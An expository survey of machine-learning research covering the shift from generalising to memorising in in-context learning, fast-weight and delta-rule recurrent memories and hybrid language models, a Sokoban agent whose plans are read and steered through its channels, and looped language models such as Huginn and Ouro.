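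It is less obvious why a network would give up a method that already gets every answer right. Singh and colleagues suggested that some attention always goes to the wrong examples, so memory can still reduce the loss slightly. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides some support for this, as in-context learning persisted when the researchers made the query match an example in the context.

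The Markov chain experiments reproduce the decline, but the network loses a different ability. The handwriting network stops relying on the context and recalls labels from its weights. A transformer that has memorised Markov chains still needs the context to identify the chain, and its predictions still improve as the sequence gets longer. It loses only the ability to predict chains that weren't in its training set.

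Park and colleagues showed that this loss can be predicted without testing any new chains. They described a transformer's forecasts on its training chains as a weighted mixture of the four strategies, estimating the weights at each stage of training. They then applied the same weights to new chains and predicted when the transformer's forecasts for them would improve or get worse. As the transformer moved from counting transitions to recalling them, its forecasts improved slightly for the training chains but got much worse for new ones.

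### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why transformers learn to generalise at all, given that memorising leads to a lower training loss. In their explanation, training favours simple strategies at first and gradually gives more weight to how well each strategy fits the data. A memorising strategy is more complex than a generalising one because it has to store every training task. Training therefore favours the generalising strategy early on and can favour the memorising strategy later.

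They expressed this as a formula for the log odds of memorising after $N$ training steps:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) \;-\; \log 2\,\left(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\right)$$

$L_G$ and $L_M$ are the average losses of the ideal generalising and memorising strategies on the training tasks, and $C_G$ and $C_M$ are their complexities. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the computer code for each strategy, together with any data it has to store, and measuring the size of the result. The three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the transformer's outputs. The predicted output is then

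$$\sigma(\eta)\,M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

where $M$ and $G$ are the outputs of the two strategies.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ times the difference in loss is 0.1, and the complexity term is 6. After 100 steps, $\eta$ is 0.1 × 10 − 6 = −5, and the memorising strategy has a weight of 0.7%. The two strategies have equal weight after 3,600 steps, and the memorising strategy has a weight of 98% after 10,000. If there were more tasks to store and the complexity term doubled to 12, the weights would become equal only after 14,400 steps, four times as many.

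Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on transformers in three settings: estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, linear regression, and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task. For each combination of network width, context length and task size, they fitted the three constants to part of the results from 11 training runs, then predicted the outputs at other stages of training and for other numbers of tasks. They did not examine the transformers' weights.

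The predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformer's outputs in linear regression and matched 92% of its answers in the labelling task. With the urns, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. Park and colleagues' method estimates new mixing weights for every stage of training and every number of tasks, so many of these comparisons would take over 900 numbers instead of the formula's three. But the formula was tested only on sequences from the training tasks, and in settings where two strategies are enough to describe the network.

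The formula also led to a new prediction, that the time before memorising takes over should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives this time as

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\left(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

More tasks make the memorising strategy more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, and the exponent magnifies both effects. In the urn experiments, the time grew this way, though the transformers took even longer than predicted with the largest numbers of tasks for which the researchers observed the change.

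### Does the network need competing circuits?

The formula and the race can both be true, because the formula describes which strategy the network's outputs resemble, while the race describes how the parts behind those strategies develop. Wurgaft and colleagues see their work as describing the forces that drive the competition. They also point out that the ability to generalise fades in the urn task, even though a one-layer transformer never forms an induction head there. A race involving induction heads therefore can't be the explanation in every case.

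But the formula leaves out some of what happens near the lower threshold. It gives one mixture for each number of tasks and training steps, but when Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on 94 chains, some formed an induction head and others didn't. Slowing the training of one circuit also moved the threshold without changing the loss or complexity of either ideal strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues could refit their constants to match the slower training, but the formula wouldn't have predicted the threshold's move.

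The accounts also differ on what happens with many tasks. In Gibson and colleagues' account, the network eventually has no room to memorise them. The formula has no fixed limit on capacity, so it predicts that the network will always end up memorising unless the two strategies become so similar that memorising offers no advantage. This can take an extremely long time, so a finite experiment may not distinguish a network that cannot memorise from one that has not yet done so.

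Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether this pattern requires circuits. They studied linear regression with models whose internal features stay fixed, so training changes only how the model combines them. These models can't develop induction heads, but they also generalised first and memorised later.

They explain this by the order in which a model learns the statistics of its training tasks. It first learns their average and spread, which are enough for a good general method. Later it learns finer details that distinguish these tasks from others drawn from the same bell curve, and these details pull its answers towards the training tasks. On this view, the model reaches the generalising solution partway through learning the memorising one.

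Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, using sets of 256 training functions. The sets differed mainly in one of these finer statistics, kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary functions, the transformers generalised and then memorised. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorising, and removing it kept them generalising to the end of training. Every set had the same number of tasks, so the number of tasks can't be the only thing that determines when a transformer memorises.

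This shows that a period of generalising followed by memorising isn't by itself evidence of competing circuits. It doesn't weaken the evidence for circuits in the Markov chain transformers, where replacing the code for a chain changed the forecasts.

### What does not yet carry over to large language models

The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 apply to one small transformer and one kind of chain. Park and colleagues found that a transformer four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it generalised from transitions. With two-state chains, which are easier to memorise, even 2,048 chains were too few for this strategy to dominate.

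The effect of size isn't consistent enough to extrapolate, either. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more, but in the handwriting experiments, wider transformers retained in-context learning for longer.

It isn't clear what the number of tasks would mean for a language model, because its tasks overlap, vary enormously in frequency and have no agreed boundaries. Words also depend on much more than the previous word. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula needs the ideal memorising and generalising strategies as inputs, and nobody can write these down for ordinary text. Turnbull and Simon leave natural language to future work.

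Singh and colleagues did not train large language models, but they saw the same decline when they replaced the handwritten characters with word representations from LLaMA. They suggested that language may delay the decline because it has so many words, most of them rare, and warned that the decline could appear as developers train small models for longer. Large language models also use recalled facts alongside new information from the prompt, which the small networks did only under certain conditions.

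When a Markov chain transformer moves from generalising to memorising, its second attention layer stops attending to matches and starts to average over the whole sequence. This resembles a change in the Pythia language models, where many of the heads that carry a representation of the task began as induction heads and later lost that behaviour. But those models got better at learning from examples in the prompt as this happened, so the change can't simply be the same loss of generalisation.

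## Recurrent language models that learn with a matrix memory

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because the total grows with the square of the text's length. Storage grows too, because a transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, one head stores 256 million numbers after a million tokens.

A recurrent network's fixed-size state avoids both costs. But an LSTM's gates depend on the previous state, so training must process a text one token at a time, while a transformer can process all the tokens at once. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews a family of recurrent networks whose state is a matrix (a table of numbers) instead of a list. A 128-by-128 matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the attention head above stores for 64 tokens. Many recent versions compute their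 gates from the input alone, so training can compute all the states in parallel.

### From fast weights to linear attention

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network of this kind in 1992. At each step, a slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, uses the input to update the weights of a fast network. These "fast weights" hold the short-term memory. Despite their name, they are part of the network's state and start at zero for each new sequence.

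In the simplest version, the slow network turns each token into a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$, as in attention, and adds the pair of key and value to the matrix $S$:

$$S \leftarrow S + v k^\top$$

The product $v k^\top$ is a matrix that contains every number in $v$ multiplied by every number in $k$. To read the memory, the network multiplies $S$ by the query. If the memory contains a single pair, the result is

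$$(v k^\top)\,q = v\,(k^\top q)$$

which is the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key. A query identical to a key of length 1 returns the value exactly, and a query perpendicular to the key returns zero. If the memory contains many pairs, the network gets the sum of their contributions.

Linear attention, which has no softmax, computes the same sum. Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a replacement for ordinary attention that needs less computation, and Schlag and colleagues connected it to Schmidhuber's fast weights in 2021. The two calculations differ only in how they group the terms, as they do when an attention layer performs a step of gradient descent. This regrouping doesn't work with a softmax. As *Anchor* (2026) explains, the softmax's exponential can't be split exactly into one part for the key and another for the query, so a standard transformer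 has to keep every entry.

### Correcting the memory

Adding works badly when information changes. Suppose the memory holds 5 at a key of length 1, and the text now says that the value is 2. Adding the new value gives 7. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 for a different purpose, reads the old value first and writes only the difference:

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - S k)\,k^\top$$

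Here $\beta$ sets how much of the difference to write. With $\beta = 1$, the memory moves from 5 to 5 + (2 − 5) = 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, it moves halfway, to 3.5.

This is one step of gradient descent. The error in recalling $v$ from $k$ is

$$L(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert S k - v\rVert^2$$

and its slope with respect to $S$ is $(Sk - v)\,k^\top$. Moving against the slope with a step size of $\beta$ gives the delta rule. Every token therefore supplies a small training example for the memory.

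The LSTM of 2001 had to learn its learning rule during training. In a DeltaNet, a language model whose layers use the delta rule, the learning rule is built in, as it is in MAML. The outer loop only has to learn which keys, values and step sizes to give the rule.

Writing a new pair can still change the value returned for an old key. Suppose the memory holds 5 at the key (1, 0) and the network then writes 2 at the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the new key already returns 0.6 × 5 = 3. The delta rule with $\beta = 1$ corrects this to 2 by subtracting 1 at the new key. Because the keys overlap, this also subtracts 0.6 at the old key, which now returns 4.4 instead of 5.

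Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, tested a small DeltaNet variant on sequences that each introduced 32 new key-value pairs. Given a key, the network chose the correct value from those in the sequence 99.95% of the time, with a memory of 32 kibibytes. Recall stayed near perfect when Larson extended the sequences with filler to a total of 1,798 tokens. Setting the first memory block to zero removed the ability, which is good evidence that the network was using that memory.

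With 48 pairs, the network stayed near chance, but Larson trained it for only a quarter as long, so this result doesn't show how many pairs it can learn to store. A transformer of the same size also stayed near chance on the main task, even after further searches for good training settings. Transformers can normally learn to look up pairs like these, so this one probably failed because of the training set-up, and Larson doesn't claim that the matrix memory is more efficient.

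### Gates for forgetting

The delta rule changes what a memory holds at one key, but a document that moves to a new subject can make most of the memory useless at once. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the rule with a forget gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$S \leftarrow \alpha S + \beta\,(v - \alpha S k)\,k^\top$$

The network first multiplies everything in the memory by $\alpha$, then moves one entry a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards its new value. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a stored 5 shrinks to 4.5 and then moves halfway towards the new value of 2, to 3.25. The network computes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each token, so it can keep $\alpha$ close to 1 while the text stays on one subject and lower it when the subject changes.

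The researchers compared the combined model, Gated DeltaNet, with Mamba-2, which has a forget gate but adds new pairs without correcting old ones, and DeltaNet, which corrects old pairs but has no forget gate. When they hid a number in about 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet retrieved it 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. When they hid it in about 4,000 tokens of essays, Gated DeltaNet retrieved it 92.2% of the time, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%.

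The delta rule has an advantage on repetitive text because writing a pair that the memory already predicts changes nothing. In essays, new pairs keep arriving and fill a memory that never clears. But the lack of a forget gate doesn't fully explain DeltaNet's low score. A DeltaNet in *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) retrieved at least 47.6% of the numbers in natural text at every length tested, so the details of training also matter.

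A gate has to be very close to 1 to preserve a memory entry for long. With a constant gate of 0.999, 37% of an entry remains after 1,000 tokens, but less than 0.005% after 10,000. Later designs give the network finer control over its memory. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forgetting rate for each dimension of the key, and Gated DeltaNet-2 has separate gates for erasing and writing.

### Small networks as memories

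A matrix can only store linear relationships between keys and values. In a test-time training layer, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, the memory can be a small neural network $f_W$ that learns while the model reads. For each token or group of tokens, the layer takes a gradient step to make $f_W(k)$ closer to $v$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \beta\,\nabla_W\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_W(k) - v\rVert^2$$

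If $f_W$ is a single matrix, this is the delta rule. The numbers in $W$ are again state, while the outer loop trains the weights that produce the keys, values and step sizes.

Titans, a design that Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni published in 2025, adds momentum and forgetting. If $M$ is a running total of recent changes, each step is

$$M \leftarrow \eta M - \theta\,\nabla L(W), \qquad W \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W + M$$

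where $L$ is the recall error, and $\eta$, $\theta$ and $\alpha$ are gates that control the momentum, the step size and the forgetting. The slope tends to be large when the memory predicts a value badly, so surprising tokens change the memory most. Momentum carries some of that change over to the tokens that follow.

A nonlinear memory is slow to train if each update has to wait for the previous one. Some designs therefore update the memory only once per chunk of text. *DeltaTTT* (2026) includes several that use chunks of 512 tokens and attention over the most recent 512 tokens.

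*Titan-Llama* (2026) adds memory networks of this kind to a pretrained language model. Attention works only within segments of the text, so the memory has to carry information between them. With the memory, the model recovered most of its full-attention performance, especially in finding single items or picking one out of several in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. It did less well at returning several values at once.

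The model even did better than full attention at picking out one of several items in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Full attention has access to the entire text, so this suggests that the original model didn't make good use of everything it stored.

*Anchor* reports that long-range recall in test-time training models depends on a few layers. Switching off the updates in the other 26 layers didn't make the model's average prediction of the next token worse, and it made the model's state 5.3 times smaller. These figures fit a 32-layer model in which six layers keep an active memory.

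### Qwen and other hybrids

Developers of large language models usually mix recurrent layers with attention layers instead of replacing attention entirely. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models, including some from the Kimi team and NVIDIA, alternate linear-attention layers with a few ordinary attention layers. Others use sliding-window attention, which looks back only a fixed distance, so memory use stays constant.

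Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention, so they store keys and values in only a quarter of their layers. This storage still grows with the text, but it is about a quarter as large as it would be with full attention in every layer.

In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an experimental preview of the Qwen4 architecture. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a summary of the technical report, the model combines Gated DeltaNet layers with sparse attention, which links each token to only some of the earlier ones. The model has 125 billion weights, 6 billion of which it uses for each token. Before any fine-tuning, it beat the much larger Qwen3.7-Plus on 8 of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the other six, with about a ninth of the training computation.

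We can't tell how much of this gain came from the recurrent layers. The model used about a third as many active weights and a third as much training text as its predecessor, and the team also changed the connections between layers, the representation of tokens and the training algorithm.

TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba has since released the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model for local use. SnipVote's *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026), an AI-written summary of the announcement, describes it as another hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and sparse attention, in which each attention lookup covers at most 2,048 tokens. A million-token context window lets the model accept texts of that length but doesn't guarantee that it can recall any given detail from them.

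### What a fixed state can recall

A state of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information, whatever the update rule. A 128 × 128 matrix has 16,384 numbers, which hold 262,144 bits at 16 bits each. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so even a perfect code could store only about 15,800 random tokens in one such matrix. The delta rule stores less. Hartl and colleagues note that the number of freely chosen values a matrix can return exactly is at most the number of dimensions in its keys, which is 128 in this example. A full model can store more text because it has many matrices and real text is more predictable than random tokens, but its capacity is still finite.

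*Integral DeltaNet* compares models with 1.3 billion weights on six tasks that require finding answers in real text. A transformer averaged 45.6%, DeltaNet 32.8% and Mamba-2 28.6%. The transformer beat DeltaNet by 65.7% to 27.4% on FDA, which involves extracting details from regulatory documents, but only by 62.8% to 60.3% on trivia questions, probably because a model can answer many of these from facts stored in its weights.

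Recall also depends on the surrounding text. *DeltaTTT* tested a Gated DeltaNet with 563 million weights, combined with a short attention window. In 32,000 tokens of repetitive filler, the model found a hidden number 98.8% of the time. In natural text, its score fell from 76.0% at 4,000 tokens to 5.0% at 32,000. When the hidden item was a long random code, the score fell from 17.6% to 1.4%. A good score on repetitive text is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a real document.

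Some of the shortfall comes from training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that recall grows with the size of the state, but that ordinary training leaves much of the capacity unused. The researchers further trained language models to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Because a model can guess many words from those just before them, they also tested how well it predicted the copy without having seen the original. They counted only the extra accuracy from having seen the passage as recall.

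A window of ordinary attention helps with recent text, but it can leave the recurrent memory underused. Hartl and colleagues trained hybrids with a window of 2,048 tokens and one attention layer for every five recurrent layers. Gated DeltaNet found every number hidden in 4,000 tokens of repetitive text without the window, but only 51.8% with it. The hybrid's score fell to 26.6% at 8,000 tokens and 12.6% at 16,000. These scores almost match the share of the text that the window covers, so the hybrid was finding the number mainly when it was inside the window.

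The same hybrids beat purely recurrent models by five to nine points on the six real-text tasks. But those texts were only about 2,000 tokens long, so nearly everything fitted in the window.

Other designs add a way to retrieve exact text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives small language models a separate copying mechanism. The mechanism improved the next-token predictions of Gated DeltaNet models on every dataset. On unfamiliar kinds of text, a purely recurrent model with the mechanism did better than an ordinary hybrid while using several times less memory. Some researchers instead store exact copies of the few pairs that the matrix predicts worst, and others enlarge the state but update only a few entries at each step.

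### KronLSTM and more selective corrections

Hartl and colleagues, who include Sepp Hochreiter, tried to reduce the interference between pairs. Under the delta rule, a correction at one key affects every overlapping key, whatever values they hold. Their model, KronLSTM, corrects only the strength of the link between a particular key and a particular value. This strength is the single number $v^\top S k$, and the rule moves it towards a target $c$:

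$$S \leftarrow S - \beta\,(v^\top S k - c)\,v k^\top$$

Correcting one stored pair affects another in proportion to the overlap between their keys multiplied by the overlap between their values. For example, if all the keys and values have length 1, and the keys overlap by 0.6 and the values by 0.5, then 30% of the correction reaches the other pair's link. If either the keys or the values are perpendicular, none of it does.

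A drawback of this selectivity is that outdated values can remain in memory. Suppose a key holds the value (1, 0) and should now hold (0, 1). The delta rule with $\beta = 1$ replaces the old value. In KronLSTM's rule, the measured link between the key and the new value is zero, so with $\beta = 1$ and $c = 1$ the rule adds the new value and leaves the old one in place. Reading the key then returns (1, 1). One key can hold several values this way, but the network needs its forget gate to remove outdated ones.

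The researchers trained KronLSTM and several competitors with 1.5 billion weights on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of hidden items that the purely recurrent models found.

| Hidden item | Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in repetitive text | Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| | KronLSTM | 66.2 | 29.4 | 11.6 |
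| Number in natural text | Gated DeltaNet | 96.0 | 45.6 | 17.8 |
| | KronLSTM | 98.2 | 60.4 | 16.0 |
| Long code in natural text | Gated DeltaNet | 54.8 | 13.0 | 5.4 |
| | KronLSTM | 73.4 | 20.4 | 11.8 |

KronLSTM did better on most of the natural-text tests, but its average on the six real-text tasks was only slightly higher than Gated DeltaNet's (30.3% against 29.8%). It did far worse on repetitive text. Hartl and colleagues attribute this to residue that builds up when the same keys recur, and they consider such repetition unrealistic. But code, tables and logs do contain repetition, so the weakness could matter in practice.

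Both models lost much of their recall between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Interference in a full memory is a more likely cause than unfamiliar lengths, which can't fully explain the decline because these lengths occurred in training. A transformer can fail more abruptly. In *Integral DeltaNet*, the transformer found 98.4% of the numbers hidden in repetitive text at one length and none at the next, while DeltaNet found them all.

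Longer training texts help up to a point. Hartl and colleagues trained KronLSTM and Gated DeltaNet-2 on texts of 32,000 tokens for the last quarter of their training. KronLSTM then did better on all the natural-text tests of 16,000 tokens or more, but both models still recalled much less at 32,000 tokens than at 16,000.

### Odd or even

Some tasks need little storage but require the network to keep a fact up to date. In the parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to report after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct answers are odd, odd, even, odd. A recurrent network could store +1 for even and −1 for odd, and multiply this number by −1 whenever it reads a 1.

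An ordinary forget gate lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a stored number but never change its sign. Addition doesn't solve the problem either, because the network would need to subtract 2 from +1 but add 2 to −1. The right amount to add depends on the current state, but the fastest linear designs compute their gates and additions without using the state. An LSTM does use it, so it can learn the task. Irie and Gershman explain that these linear designs trade some of the calculations a fully recurrent network can perform for parallel training.

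The delta rule can solve parity if it is allowed to overshoot. Suppose the memory holds 1, and at every 1 in the string the network writes 0 with $\beta = 2$. The first 1 changes the stored number to 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1, and the next changes it back to −1 + 2 × (0 + 1) = 1. At a 0 in the string, the network sets $\beta$ to 0, which leaves the stored number unchanged. Writing 0 multiplies the stored number by $1 - \beta$, so its sign flips only if $\beta$ is greater than 1. Many models limit $\beta$ to between 0 and 1, but Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that raising the limit to 2 lets linear recurrent networks track states such as parity.

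Standard attention has a different problem. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a string of $n$ symbols, changing one symbol moves the average by only $1/n$, so odd and even become harder to tell apart as the string grows. Repeating a transformer's layers adds steps of calculation, which is a form of recurrence over depth instead of over the text.

Hartl and colleagues trained three recurrent designs on sequences of up to 128 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 1,024. Gated DeltaNet and KronLSTM did about equally well on parity and on tracking rearrangements of three objects, and both did better than Mamba-3. Mamba-3 was best at modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

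A network that succeeds at the training length may still fail on longer strings, because a small inaccuracy compounds. These networks can bring $\beta$ close to 2 but never exactly to 2. With $\beta = 1.99$, each 1 in the string multiplies the stored number by −0.99. After 128 ones, the number is 28% of its original size, but after 1,024 it is about 0.003%. Its sign is still correct, but a tiny error elsewhere in the memory could outweigh it.

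The KronLSTM that Hartl and colleagues tested on parity also differs from their language models, in which $\beta$ always stays below 1. Those models can't use the overshooting method, so the parity results don't show that the language models can track changing facts in a text.

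## A Sokoban network that plans, and language models that repeat their layers

A recurrent network's state can hold the intermediate results of a calculation as well as a record of earlier inputs. If the network receives the same input again, it gets no new information, but it can continue the calculation by applying its layers to its previous results. Repeating layers therefore adds computation without adding weights. Researchers have studied this use of recurrence most closely in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

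### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level can no longer be solved. An early mistake can make a level unsolvable long before the failure is visible.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free reinforcement learning to train an agent on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. The agent has three LSTM layers, each with 32 memory cells for every square of the grid, and every update combines a square's values with those of its neighbours. Before each move, the agent runs the three layers three times, so it performs nine layers of computation with only three layers of weights. Its state carries over to the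 next move.

After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and I2A, an agent designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%. An LSTM whose state wasn't laid out as a grid solved 74%, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the agent's performance.

Guez and colleagues also compared networks with nine layer applications each. A network with nine different layers, each used once, learned more slowly than one with three layers used three times, but ended up performing about as well. A single layer used nine times did worse. When the researchers trained networks on harder levels, the one with nine different layers reached 94%, and the one with three repeated layers, which had fewer weights, reached 91.5%.

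They then made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before the first move. The board didn't change while the agents waited, but their success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. Ordinary LSTM agents didn't improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent to find out why waiting helps. Six waiting steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly with more than 16. On levels that the agent solved only with the wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

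The agent also sometimes delayed on its own, walking in a circle without touching a box even though every step reduced its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that most of them served to give it more time to compute.

### Reading and changing the plan

Better play after a delay suggests planning but doesn't prove it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

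They looked for plans by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. One probe took the 32 numbers for a square and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own movements. Both did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the agent's state contained information about future moves that a simple classifier couldn't get from the board. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait, the predictions became more accurate with each repetition of the layers.

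In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, a similar probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed what the agent did. They built levels in which the agent normally took a short route instead of a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. With this change in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of the same size. For routes along which it pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

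These levels were simple and made for the experiment. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box in a chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Some directions would have trapped the box, so they also measured how often they could redirect it in at least one of the three alternative directions, which was 82.5% of the time. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

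### How a route grows and disappears

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan from the network's channels without probes. Each channel holds one number per square, and the network's three layers have 96 channels. The researchers identified 59 as path channels, which represent the agent's future moves. If a "box right" channel is high at a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

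The weights between these channels build a plan in four stages:

1. The image of the board activates a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these short segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these values back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
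4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going right then down, or down then right. Both routes were active at first, but within about two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

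They also erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels matter most for remembering the plan, but they aren't the whole mechanism, and the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the other channels.

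Knowing the mechanism let the researchers extend the agent's abilities. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where routes are short, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of connection in four other networks trained from different random starts.

### Does this count as search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search. They found no stored value for each plan, and the number of waiting steps a level needed didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

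The mechanism described in 2025 meets more of this definition. The network develops competing routes and selects one, and cutting the connections between the routes shows how the selection works. The network also evaluates routes, but crudely. A route weakens if it hits a wall and strengthens if it reaches a target, but its strength doesn't reflect its length, even though every step reduces the reward.

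The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first. If a route grows by one square from each end with every repetition, an eight-square route is complete after four repetitions and a twelve-square route after six. By then, the shorter route may already have suppressed the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this weakness to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

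The evidence therefore supports the claim that the agent does a limited kind of search, in which partial routes compete, but not that it compares the expected rewards of complete plans. The 2025 paper also calls the agent a mesa-optimiser that pursues a goal, a description that depends on accepting the strength of a route as a learned measure of value.

Planning doesn't require recurrence. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, although such an agent has to work out its plan from scratch at every move.

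### Language models with a loop

Language models can repeat their layers in the same way before they predict the next token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights but only eight layers. The first two layers turn the text into lists of numbers, $e$. The next four form a loop, $R$, and the last two turn the result into a forecast. Each pass through the loop calculates

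$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

starting from random numbers $s_0$. This is the equation of a recurrent network that receives the same input at every step. The input has to return each time for the same reason that gradient descent needs the data at every step and not only its current estimate. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The researchers trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens and varied the number of loops at random, averaging about 32. Two earlier attempts had failed. In the first, the loop made the states of all tokens nearly identical. In the second, the network learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops were no better than one.

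The table gives the successful model's accuracy on simple science questions (ARC-Easy), a test of what pronouns refer to (WinoGrande) and the MMLU exam.

| Loops | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 55.6% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 57.8% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 59.4% | 31.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |

On ARC-Easy, each added loop raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points between one and four loops, 2.2 between four and eight, 0.3 between eight and 16, and 0.1 after that. On MMLU, the model did noticeably better than guessing only with more than eight loops.

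The useful number of loops also depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The extra loops apparently helped the model use the examples.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes diminishing returns with a formula. Its models have four layers, which they repeat up to 12 times. If $D$ is the total number of layers the text passes through, then

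$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. Under this rule, going from six loops to 12 adds only as much accuracy as going from one to two.

### Ouro and its exit gate

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two larger-scale looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. One has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. Both run their whole stack of layers four times. The researchers started with eight loops but halved the number after sudden jumps in the training loss.

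Easy tokens may not need every loop, so Ouro has a gate that gives a probability of stopping, $\lambda_t$, after each one. The chance of having stopped by loop $n$ is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t)$$

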